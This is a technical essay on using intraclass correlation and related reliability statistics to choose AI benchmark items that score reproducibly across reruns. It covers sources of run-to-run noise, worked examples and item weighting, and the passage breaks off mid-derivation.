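# Using intraclass correlation to select benchmark items that score reproducibly across reruns

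## Why benchmark scores change between reruns, and what intraclass correlation measures

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one complete attempt at the benchmark by one model under fixed settings, and its score is usually the share of items the model passes or its average mark per item. A rerun repeats the attempt with nothing deliberately changed, and often gives a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Identical runs can therefore differ by as much as a published improvement of two or three points.

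Psychologists and medical researchers have long faced the same problem when people take a test twice and score differently. They usually use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares lasting differences between the subjects measured with the variation in repeated measurements of the same subject. A benchmark designer could compute the ICC for each item and keep the items that score reproducibly. Whether this helps depends on why the repeated scores vary and on what exactly the ICC measures.

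### Where the scatter comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. When a setting called temperature is above zero, the pick is random, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so one different token can change the rest of the output. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then took different approaches to the problem.

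Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes this random draw as the closest analogue to classical retest error and as usually minimal for items with a right-or-wrong answer. That is plausible for short answers, but scores on long tasks can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs.

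Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output often changes between runs because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum differs in its final bits when the last two numbers are swapped. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the size and shape of the batch. The arithmetic behind one answer therefore depends on what other people sent at the same moment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last bit is enough to change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was more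 probable than "have" in one answer (49.75 to 43.91 percent) and slightly less probable in another (46.64 to 46.65 percent).

Scores can change between reruns because the batch changes, even when the calculation repeats exactly for a given batch, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which follows an argument by He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab. The paper calls the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, incomplete.

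The effect can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points. Because they varied the hardware and batch size deliberately, these figures describe sensitivity to the setup more than variation between plain reruns, although batch size also varies in ordinary use on a shared server. Bjarnason and colleagues tested plain reruns. One of their agents, built on the model Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8 and 25.2 percent at temperature zero and between 21.4 and 26.4 percent at temperature 0.6. Temperature zero did not reduce the standard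 deviation in any of their comparisons.

An evaluator who controls the server can remove this part of the noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose results do not depend on the batch, at an average slowdown of about 34 percent. The software also accepts a random seed with each request, so runs above temperature zero repeat as well. Users of commercial interfaces mostly lack that control. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn tested six models in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024), and only the one they ran on their own machine always gave identical answers under a fixed seed. Even when a fixed seed makes a score repeat, that score is only one of many the model could have received.

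On benchmarks for agents, which act through tools over many steps, the infrastructure around the model can also change the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a strict memory limit could kill a task during a momentary spike when it would otherwise have succeeded. Between the strictest and the loosest resource settings, the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 6 points. Most of that gap comes from the difference between setups, but memory spikes also vary between reruns of the same setup. Anthropic's engineers also saw pass rates change with the time of day, though they had not measured this effect formally. The cause is probably that the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, which matters most when tasks have a time limit.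 In version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and the leading models then rarely or never ran out of time.

Web services and software packages also change over time. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, counts this drift among the standard defects of agent benchmarks. Drift shifts later scores in one direction, so it is a different problem from scatter around a stable average.

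The last source of variation is the grader. Automatic tests mostly give the same result for the same work, but many benchmarks use a second language model as judge, and its output varies for all the reasons above. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to its judges 50 times and found that pooling their verdicts improved reliability up to about 20 trials, with little gain after that.

Researchers can sometimes measure the grader's noise separately from the agent's. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Retraining and rescoring a finished program changed its AUC by no more than about 0.0002. Across whole runs of the same agent with the same model, the standard deviation was typically 0.0107,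 roughly fifty times as much, so nearly all the noise arose while the agent worked.

Researchers use "seed variance" both for run-to-run noise, which here means variation in one finished model's score between reruns, and for differences between models trained with different random seeds. A rerun doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Training again with a new seed produces different weights, and so a different model with its own true average score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. Those differences matter when judging whether one training method is better than another, but they don't show how much a finished model's score will vary between reruns.

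### The coefficient

The statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) explained the ICC using the heights of many pairs of brothers. If we know which brother in each pair is older, we can correlate the older brothers' heights with the younger brothers', using a separate mean and spread for each group. This is an interclass correlation. If we don't know who is older, or it doesn't matter, we treat all the brothers as one class with a common mean and spread, and the result is an intraclass correlation. In Fisher's simpler interpretation, each measurement is the sum of a part that family members share, with variance A, and a part specific to the individual, with variance B. The intraclass correlation is then A / (A + B), the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part.

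An ICC can be clearly above zero and still be small. In one of Fisher's examples, which used 100 seed pods from each of 60 redbud trees, the ICC for failed ovules was 0.068. This was more than eleven standard errors from zero, so the trees certainly differed, but differences between trees accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation among pods.

To get from families to retest reliability, replace the brothers with repeated measurements of one person, or with repeated runs of one model. The one-way model then reads

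score = overall mean + lasting effect + run error

The lasting effect belongs to the thing measured and is the same in every run. Its variance is the between variance. The run error is a fresh draw each time, averages zero and is independent of everything else, and its variance is the within variance. Random sampling, batch effects, killed tasks and wavering judges all go into that one term. The coefficient is

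ICC = between variance / (between variance + within variance)

The ICC is also the ordinary correlation between scores from two runs of the same model. The runs share only the lasting effect, so the covariance of their scores equals the between variance, and dividing by the variance of a single score gives the ratio above. Noise therefore weakens the correlation between two different measurements, multiplying it by the square root of the product of their ICCs (Wang, Bridgeford and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical Analysis of Data Repeatability Measures*). If the true scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 and each benchmark has an ICC of 0.65, single-run scores will correlate at about 0.59.

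A high intraclass correlation does not show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly reliable but wrong.

### A worked example

In this example, four models each run three times on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

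| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 62 | 65 | 65 |
| B | 65 | 59 | 59 | 61 |
| C | 56 | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| D | 57 | 57 | 54 | 56 |

Model A's scores differ from its own mean by 3, −3 and 0, and the squares of these deviations add up to 18. The sums for the other three models are 24, 8 and 6, for a total of 56. Each model's three deviations must sum to zero, so only two are independent, which makes eight across the four models. The within mean square is therefore 56 / 8 = 7, which directly estimates the within variance, or noise.

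The overall mean is 60, and the four model means lie 5, 1, −2 and −4 from it. Their squares add up to 46. Multiply by the three runs per model, divide by the number of models less one, and the between mean square is 3 × 46 / 3 = 46. This is not yet the between variance, because an average of three runs still contains some noise. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive, the between mean square estimates k times the between variance plus the within variance, where k is the number of runs. So the between variance is (46 − 7) / 3 = 13, and the ICC is 13 / (13 + 7) = 0.65. The same result comes straight from the mean squares:

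ICC = (between mean square − within mean square) / (between mean square + (k − 1) × within mean square) = 39 / 60 = 0.65

Without model A, the strongest, the ICC falls to 0.40. The within-model variance hardly changes, from 7 to 6.3, but the remaining models' scores are closer together. An ICC therefore depends on which things are being compared as well as on how they are measured. With models in the rows, it describes how well scores separate models, while the same calculation with items in the rows describes how well scores separate items.

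### Which form of the coefficient

Software packages offer several ICCs, which can give very different values on the same data. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) is the standard guide to them, written for studies in which judges rate a number of targets. Form (1,1) is the one-way coefficient above, for targets that each have their own random set of judges. In form (2,1), the same judges rate every target and are treated as a sample from a larger population of judges. This form measures agreement, so differences in the judges' general severity count as error. Form (3,1) also has the same judges rate every target, but treats them as the only judges of interest. It ignores differences in severity and measures only whether the judges are consistent with one another.

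Each single-rating form has an averaged version, (1,k), (2,k) or (3,k), which measures the reliability of the mean of k ratings. The (3,k) version also assumes that no judge is harsher or more lenient towards some targets than others, and it equals Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability measure for questionnaires. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges of very different severity rate six targets. The single-rating forms give 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71, and the averaged forms give 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91.

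In a plain rerun of a benchmark, the columns of the score table have no meaning. Model A's first run has nothing in common with model B's first run except the number. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say the same of their seed numbers, which no part of their code reads. Shuffling the scores within a row should therefore not change the intraclass correlation. The one-way form meets this requirement, but the two-way forms do not. Wang and colleagues even call the two-way forms irrelevant to retest reliability.

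But columns can become meaningful by accident. Suppose the evaluator runs all four models on the same three afternoons, and an overloaded server lowers every score by 6 points on the second afternoon.

| Form | Treatment of differences between columns | Original table | Run 2 lower by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Inseparable from run error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| (2,1) | Separate, counted as error | 0.65 | 0.34 |
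| (3,1) | Separate, ignored | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Liljequist and colleagues use this pattern to check for systematic differences between columns by computing all three forms. If the values are nearly equal, no column differs systematically from the others, and the one-way form is safe to use. If (3,1) is clearly higher than (2,1), there is a systematic difference, and they regard the one-way figure as invalid. For benchmarks, a better solution is to start each model's runs at separate, randomly chosen times, which makes the runs interchangeable. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several times and days for much the same reason.

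### Reading the number

An ICC of 0.65 is "moderate" under one set of labels and "good" under another. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) labels values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. These labels are conventions from clinical research. For example, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses them to grade measurements of arm movement. An older scheme by Cicchetti and Sparrow puts its cutoffs at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* describes both schemes and reports that most authors follow the older one, but that there is no standard acceptable value. It restricts the Koo and Li labels to studies with at least 30 varied targets and three raters, and recommends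 applying them to the confidence interval rather than the single estimate. Four models are far too few to meet that condition. Neither scheme refers to benchmarks, where the ICC a user needs depends on how small a difference between models the user wants to detect.

A low ICC for one run does not condemn the average of several. Averaging n runs leaves the between variance as it is and divides the within variance by n, provided the run errors are independent. Put that into the ratio and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula:

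reliability of the average of n runs = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.65, three runs give 1.95 / 2.30 = 0.85, the same as form (1,k) gives for the original table. Five runs give 0.90 and ten give 0.95, so the later runs buy much less than the early ones. Shrout and Fleiss also use the formula in reverse, to find how many ratings a target reliability requires:

n = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))

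For a target of 0.90, this gives 4.8, which rounds up to five runs. They advise using the lower confidence limit of the ICC instead of the estimate, since a pilot study may overestimate it. The runs need to be independent here too, because if all five happen on the same afternoon, averaging will not remove errors caused by conditions that afternoon.

The reliability of an average applies only to averages of the same number of measurements. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the mean rating of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90. The investigator then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 and was not reported in the study. Similarly, if the average of ten benchmark runs has a reliability of 0.95, a single run has a reliability of about 0.66.

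## Correlation across items and correlation across models answer different questions

The full results of a benchmark have three dimensions: model, item and run. Suppose 20 models each attempt 300 items five times. That makes 6,000 model-item pairs with five scores each. An evaluator can compute three kinds of ICC from these scores.

| Coefficient | Scores used | Things told apart | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
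| Across-items ICC | One model, all items | Items | Does this model pass and fail the same items in every run? |
| Item's across-models ICC | One item, all models | Models | Do the same models pass this item in every run? |
| Total-score ICC | Whole-benchmark scores, all models | Models | Do the models keep the same scores in every run? |

The example has 20 across-items ICCs (one per model), 300 across-models ICCs (one per item), and one total-score ICC. Only the across-models ICC gives each item its own value, so a designer choosing items by ICC needs that one.

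### Pass/fail scores

Many benchmarks score each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p be one model's pass rate on an item, meaning the share of runs it would pass if it repeated the item indefinitely. The variance of its score on that item across runs is then p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when the model always passes or always fails.

The within variance is the mean of p(1 − p) over the items, and the between variance is Var(p), the variance of the pass rates. Now pick an item and a run at random. The score is 1 with probability p̄, the mean pass rate, so its total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). The two parts add up to exactly this total:

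Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p) = (mean of p² − p̄²) + (p̄ − mean of p²) = p̄(1 − p̄)

The ICC is therefore

ICC = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The same algebra works for one item and many models, with the means and the variance taken over models.

At a given mean pass rate the total variance is fixed, so when run-to-run noise falls, between variance rises by the same amount. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off in the differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run noise was larger than the variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

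### What the across-items ICC is good for

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting the across-items ICC next to accuracy. They computed its one-way form for agents on the GAIA and FRAMES benchmarks.

This coefficient helps an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more runs or more items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. If the problems are a sample from a larger pool, then

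variance of a model's score = (between variance + within variance / runs) / items

Extra runs shrink only the within variance, while extra items shrink both terms, so even unlimited runs can cut the variance by at most a factor of 1/ICC. The ICCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. For the median model the limit was 1.34, and unlimited runs would have narrowed its confidence interval by only about 14 percent. Run-to-run noise was small because on about 80 percent of the problems a model passed all five runs or failed all five.

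The calculation changes if the user cares only about these 99 problems. Differences in difficulty are then not a source of error, and enough runs will remove all the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues show that treating all 495 results for a model as independent ignores this distinction. The resulting confidence interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

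The across-items ICC describes a set of items, so it cannot rank the items within that set. Its between-item variance is the spread of pass rates across the set, and a single item has no such spread. With only one model, a designer can estimate an item's noise only as p(1 − p), where p is the item's pass rate, and this value depends only on how far p is from 0.5.

A high across-items ICC doesn't mean that the benchmark can separate models. If two models always pass the same 60 items out of 100 and fail the other 40, Var(p) and p̄(1 − p̄) are both 0.24 for each model, so the ICC is 1. But both models score 60 in every run, so rerunning the benchmark can't separate them.

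A benchmark can also separate models reliably when its across-items ICC is 0. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.5 on each of 100 items and another has a pass rate of 0.7 on each. Both have an across-items ICC of 0 because neither model's pass rate varies between items. Their average scores are 50 and 70, with standard deviations of only 5.0 and 4.6 points, so the better model will score higher in more than 99 percent of single-run comparisons.

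Mustahsan and colleagues recommend that a developer replacing one agent with another trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. Under this rule, the developer would distrust the 20-point gain in the example just given because the ICC stays at 0, even though the gain is real. A developer who needs an agent to behave predictably on each task can look directly at the within variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

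### Four items, three models

The item's across-models ICC uses the same formula, with models in place of items. In this invented example, we know the true pass rates, and model A is the strongest and model C the weakest.

| Item | A | B | C | Between variance | Within variance | Across-models ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
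| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.222 | 0 | 1 |

For item 2, the mean pass rate is 0.5 and the deviations from it are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Their squares add up to 0.32, and dividing by three gives a between-model variance of 0.107. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ICC is 0.43. Dividing by three treats A, B and C as the whole population of models. If they are a sample from a larger population, the divisor is two and the ICC becomes 0.53.

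All three models pass item 1 in every run, so it has no variance of either kind and its intraclass correlation is 0/0, which is undefined. The item doesn't separate these three models, though it might separate them from a weaker one. Each model has about a 50% chance of passing item 3. On item 4, each model gets the same result in every run and the results differ between models, so the item has the highest possible intraclass correlation.

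A designer who tested only model B would see none of this. B's run variance is zero on items 1 and 4 and 0.25 on both items 2 and 3, so the designer couldn't tell an item that ranks the three models correctly from a coin toss.

Psychologists call the corresponding property of a questionnaire or exam item its item-score reliability. *Methods for Estimating Item-Score Reliability* (Zijlmans, van der Ark and colleagues, 2018) gives several uses for it, including choosing a single question to stand in for a whole test. It is harder to measure in people because, as Wang points out, they can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times.

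### Reproducibility and discrimination

Item 4 has a perfect ICC, but only the weakest model passes it. The answer key may be wrong. If so, A and B answer correctly and are marked wrong every time, while C passes by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. The key is the same in every run, so the scoring error repeats, and the worst item in a benchmark can have the highest ICC.

The ICC can't detect this because it ignores which models pass. If A and C exchanged pass rates on item 4, the strongest model would be the only one to pass, and the ICC would still be 1. To catch the error, a designer needs to know the item's discrimination, which is how strongly success on the item goes with a high score on the rest of the benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures it as the correlation, across models, between the item score and the total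 score on all the other items. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, one question had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below it, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them. (The paper also uses "ICC", but for "item characteristic curve", a plot of success on an item against overall score.)

Reproducibility and discrimination are connected by the rule from the previous section for how noise weakens a correlation:

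discrimination = correlation of true scores × √(item's across-models ICC × ICC of the rest of the benchmark)

Suppose the four items belong to a long benchmark, and A, B and C reliably score 80, 60 and 40 on the rest of it. The ICC of the rest is then practically 1. Item 2's true scores correlate perfectly with those on the rest, so its discrimination is √0.43, or 0.65. Discrimination is 0 for item 3 and −0.87 for item 4.

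So the square root of the ICC is an upper limit on discrimination. An item with a very low ICC can't discriminate well in a single run, but an item with a high ICC may discriminate well, badly or in the wrong direction. Averaging several runs raises the limit if the models really differ on the item. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise the ICC of item 2 to 0.79 and its discrimination to 0.89, but item 3 would stay at zero with any number of runs.

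Items like item 4 exist in real benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four common faults: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a question that tests some skill other than the intended one. Inconsistent grading adds noise and lowers the ICC, and ambiguity may too. But a wrong key or a grader with a fixed flaw has the same effect in every run.

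*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives examples of such steady faults. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places. In the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds by mistake scored better. Faults like these can change a ranking a lot. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest afterwards.

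Truong and colleagues used weak or negative correlations to find faulty items. They proved that if a single ability underlies the whole benchmark and the total score captures it, every item must correlate positively with the total. They used correlations between items to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the correlations found faulty questions much more efficiently than two simpler signals, the variance of the models' answers and an agreement measure called Fleiss' kappa. Neither of these signals depends on whether the stronger models are the ones that pass. The same is true of the ICC, although the study did not use reruns and so did not test the ICC directly.

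A negative correlation is a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. Model C might have a skill that A and B lack, and Truong and colleagues show that negative correlations can arise when a benchmark draws on several abilities. Negative correlations can also arise by chance. Wang warns that when run noise is high, nobody can reliably attribute it to particular questions.

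### From items to the total score

The total-score ICC depends on how the items work together. When an evaluator adds up item scores, the run variances simply add, provided the run errors are independent. The between variance of the total also includes the covariances between items:

between variance of total = sum of the items' between variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs of items

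Covariance between two items raises the between-model variance of the total score when the same models do well on both, and lowers it when different models do well on each. In the four-item example, the items' between-model variances add up to 0.329, but items 2 and 4 have a covariance of −0.133, which counts twice in the total and leaves a between-model variance of 0.062. The run variances add up to 0.393, so the total-score ICC is 0.062 / 0.455 = 0.14.

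The total also puts the models in the wrong order. C passes 2.6 items on average, A passes 2.4 and B passes 2.0. Removing item 4 would change the averages to 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.6 for C, which is the right order. It would also raise the total-score ICC to 0.21, even though item 4 is the only item with a perfect ICC of its own.

The same problem can affect a screen based on between variance alone. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) selects benchmark items by how much their scores vary between AI systems, and describes this variance as each item's contribution to the variance of the systems' overall scores. That is a reasonable approximation if the systems rank in mostly the same order from item to item. But item 4 has the largest between variance of the four items, and its net contribution to the variance of the overall scores is negative.

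For this reason psychologists judge methods of choosing items by their effect on the whole test. Zijlmans, Tijmstra and colleagues (2019) compared item-score reliability with the correlation between an item and the rest of the test in *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction*. They scored each criterion by how closely its order for adding or removing items matched an ideal order derived from the reliability of the total score.

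### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in full in 1972, splits the variance of scores into more than two parts. The researcher first decides what the scores should tell apart, known as the object of measurement, and which conditions should make no difference to the result. The next step is to estimate how much variance comes from each source, and the last is to use the estimates to plan how many items, judges or runs a future study needs. For models that attempt items repeatedly, the basic equation is

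score = overall mean + model effect + item effect + model-by-item interaction + run error

The model effect is how far a model's average score lies above or below the overall mean, and the item effect is how far an item's average score does. The interaction is a model's strength or weakness on a particular item that persists across reruns and that the model and item effects don't predict. A model that has memorized one item has a large interaction on that item.

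An item's between-model variance includes both the model effect and the model-by-item interaction. In the four-item example, this variance averages 0.082, of which only 0.004 comes from differences in the models' average pass rates and 0.078 comes from the interaction. The item's across-models ICC treats all of this variance as signal, though most of it does nothing to separate the models overall.

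If the purpose is to rank models, and the items are a sample from a larger pool, the share of score variance due to models is the generalizability coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / items + run variance / (items × runs))

Item variance does not appear in this formula, because every model faces the same items and a hard set lowers all the scores together. Item variance does matter when a model has to reach a particular score, such as 80 percent. The coefficient for that purpose is the index of dependability, which counts differences in item difficulty as error. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (National Council on Measurement in Education, 2025) gives an example in which the people tested have a variance of 0.25. The error variance is 0.09 for ranking them and 0.12 for judging their level, so the coefficient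 is 0.74 for ranking and 0.68 for level.

The total-score ICC from plain reruns is usually higher than the generalizability coefficient. A rerun uses the same items, so the interactions between models and items repeat and count as lasting differences between models. In the formula, the interaction variance divided by the number of items moves from the error to the signal.

| Design | Total-score ICC | Generalizability coefficient |
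|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 100 items, 10 runs | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 items, 1 run | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Adding runs raises the total-score ICC towards 1, but with 100 items the generalizability coefficient can't rise above 0.93. The remaining error comes from the choice of items, and only more items will reduce it. The total-score ICC is the right coefficient for checking whether the same benchmark would give the same result again, while the generalizability coefficient is right for checking whether another benchmark built from the same pool would give a similar result.

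The same applies to other features that stay fixed during a rerun. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, explains that agreement between runs with one prompt and one rating model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. Anand measured how much the choice of judge matters by having nine language models score the answers of dozens of AI systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the generalizability coefficient with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the benchmark had. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit rose to 0.80. The limit exists because each judge favors some systems over others on every item and in every run, so reruns with a single judge would not reveal it. The limit almost disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks.

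### Why the interaction needs repeated runs

A single run gives each model one score per item, which isn't enough to tell luck from a lasting strength. Suppose model A passes item 1 and fails item 2, while model B fails item 1 and passes item 2. Each model may be reliably good at one of the items, or all four results may have been coin tosses. If the strengths are real, the pattern will repeat in a second run, but if all the pass rates are 0.5, it will repeat only one time in 16.

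The variance estimates have the same difficulty with one run, because the scatter left after removing the model and item averages estimates the sum of the interaction and run variances, which no calculation can separate. With several runs of every model-item pair, the variation among repeated scores of the same pair estimates the run variance alone. Subtraction then gives the interaction variance, as it gave the between variance in the previous section's worked example. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's simulated benchmark data, the estimated interaction was badly inflated with one run per pair and approached the true value as the number of runs grew.

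A medical study illustrates how much stable variance can go undetected in a single run. In *Distinguishing between enduring and dynamic concussion symptoms*, 145 people answered a 16-item questionnaire on three occasions. Lasting differences between people accounted for 30.0 percent of the variance, lasting person-by-item interactions for 19.8 percent, and the residual, which changed between occasions, for 40.8 percent. With only one occasion, the researchers could not have separated the interactions from the residual, so they could not have known that about a third of that combined 60 percent was stable.

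An item's across-models ICC requires repeated runs to separate the interaction, which belongs in the numerator, from run noise, which belongs only in the denominator. Each run must also produce a new answer. When Anand first sent repeated requests to the judges, the service that relayed them returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the run variance appeared to be zero. If this happened during item screening, every item on which the models' scores differed would have an ICC of 1.

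## When dropping noisy items helps a comparison and when it harms it

A noisy item makes a benchmark less reliable at ranking the better of two models first, because chance can push the item's result either way. But the item may also favor the better model, and dropping it then throws away evidence.

Two models are usually compared with a z-score, the difference between their scores divided by the standard error of that difference. If the models are equally good, chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1 in either direction 32 percent of the time, and beyond 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance, 5 percent of the time. The examples below use the same items in every run, so the standard error includes only run-to-run noise. Conclusions about a wider pool of items would also need to count the choice of items as a source of error, which would raise the standard error by less than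 1 percent in the two cases that follow.

### Two benchmarks of 200 items

Suppose models A and B each run once on 200 items. On the 100 informative items, A has a pass rate of 0.6 and B has a pass rate of 0.5. A pass/fail score has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the difference between their scores on one item has a noise variance of 0.49.

In case 1, both models always pass or both always fail each of the other 100 items, so A's lead comes entirely from the informative items. A passes 10 more items than B on average, and the standard deviation of this lead is √(100 × 0.49) = 7 items. As shares of all 200 items, the lead is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.035, which gives z = 1.43. A will usually score higher, but its lead will be significant only about 30 percent of the time.

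Dropping the variable items leaves 100 items on which the models tie in every run. The scores are then perfectly reproducible but contain no information about which model is better. Instead, averaging four runs of each model on all 200 items halves the standard error and doubles z to 2.86, so the lead reaches significance about 82 percent of the time.

Dropping the 100 steady items would leave z at 1.43, because halving the number of items doubles both the difference and its standard error. Steady items take computing time but don't make the comparison less precise, and real benchmarks have many of them. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 items in all three of their runs.

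In case 2, the other 100 items are coin flips for both models. Each adds 0.5 to the variance of the lead but doesn't change its expected value. The lead is still 10 items, but its standard deviation rises to √(49 + 50) = 9.95, and z falls to 1.01. Dropping the coin flips brings z back to 1.43. Running the full benchmark twice would give 1.42, so dropping them gives about the same precision with a quarter of the attempts.

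| Expected z | All items, one run | Informative items only | Other items only | All items, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | Always a tie | 2.86 |
| Case 2 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 0 | 2.01 |

So screening can help a great deal if it removes the right items, but the two kinds of noisy item look almost alike. The noise variance is 0.49 for an informative item and 0.50 for a coin flip. For these two models, the across-models ICC is 0.0025 / 0.2475, or about 0.01, for an informative item and 0 for a coin flip. The usual cut-offs, such as 0.4 or 0.5, reject both kinds, which leaves no items in case 2.

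Wang shows the gain from averaging by comparing two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores were close, and one prediction per question gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5 without dropping any questions. Averaging over checkpoints works the same way as averaging over reruns, although each checkpoint is a slightly different model. The gain was large because noise in the predictions contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did.

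But with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions, each of which one model answers correctly 60 percent of the time and another 61 percent. A single run can't separate the models, since the standard error of the difference is 7 points. Unlimited runs would separate them with certainty. If each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100. A high z-score shows that a difference is real, but the user still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

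### The best weight for each item

Dropping an item gives it a weight of 0, and keeping it gives it a weight of 1. Allowing any weight in between, or above, shows what each item is worth. For each item, let d be A's pass rate minus B's, v the noise variance of the difference between their scores, and w the item's weight. If the run errors are independent, the weighted total has

z² = (sum of w × d)² / (sum of w² × v)

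To find the largest possible value, write each product w × d as (w√v) × (d/√v). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares:

(sum of w × d)² ≤ (sum of w² × v) × (sum of d² / v)

Dividing both sides by the sum of w² × v shows that z² can't exceed the sum of d² / v. It reaches that limit when w√v is proportional to d/√v, which means that w is proportional to d / v. So

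best weight = expected difference / noise variance

attainable z² = sum over items of (expected difference² / noise variance)

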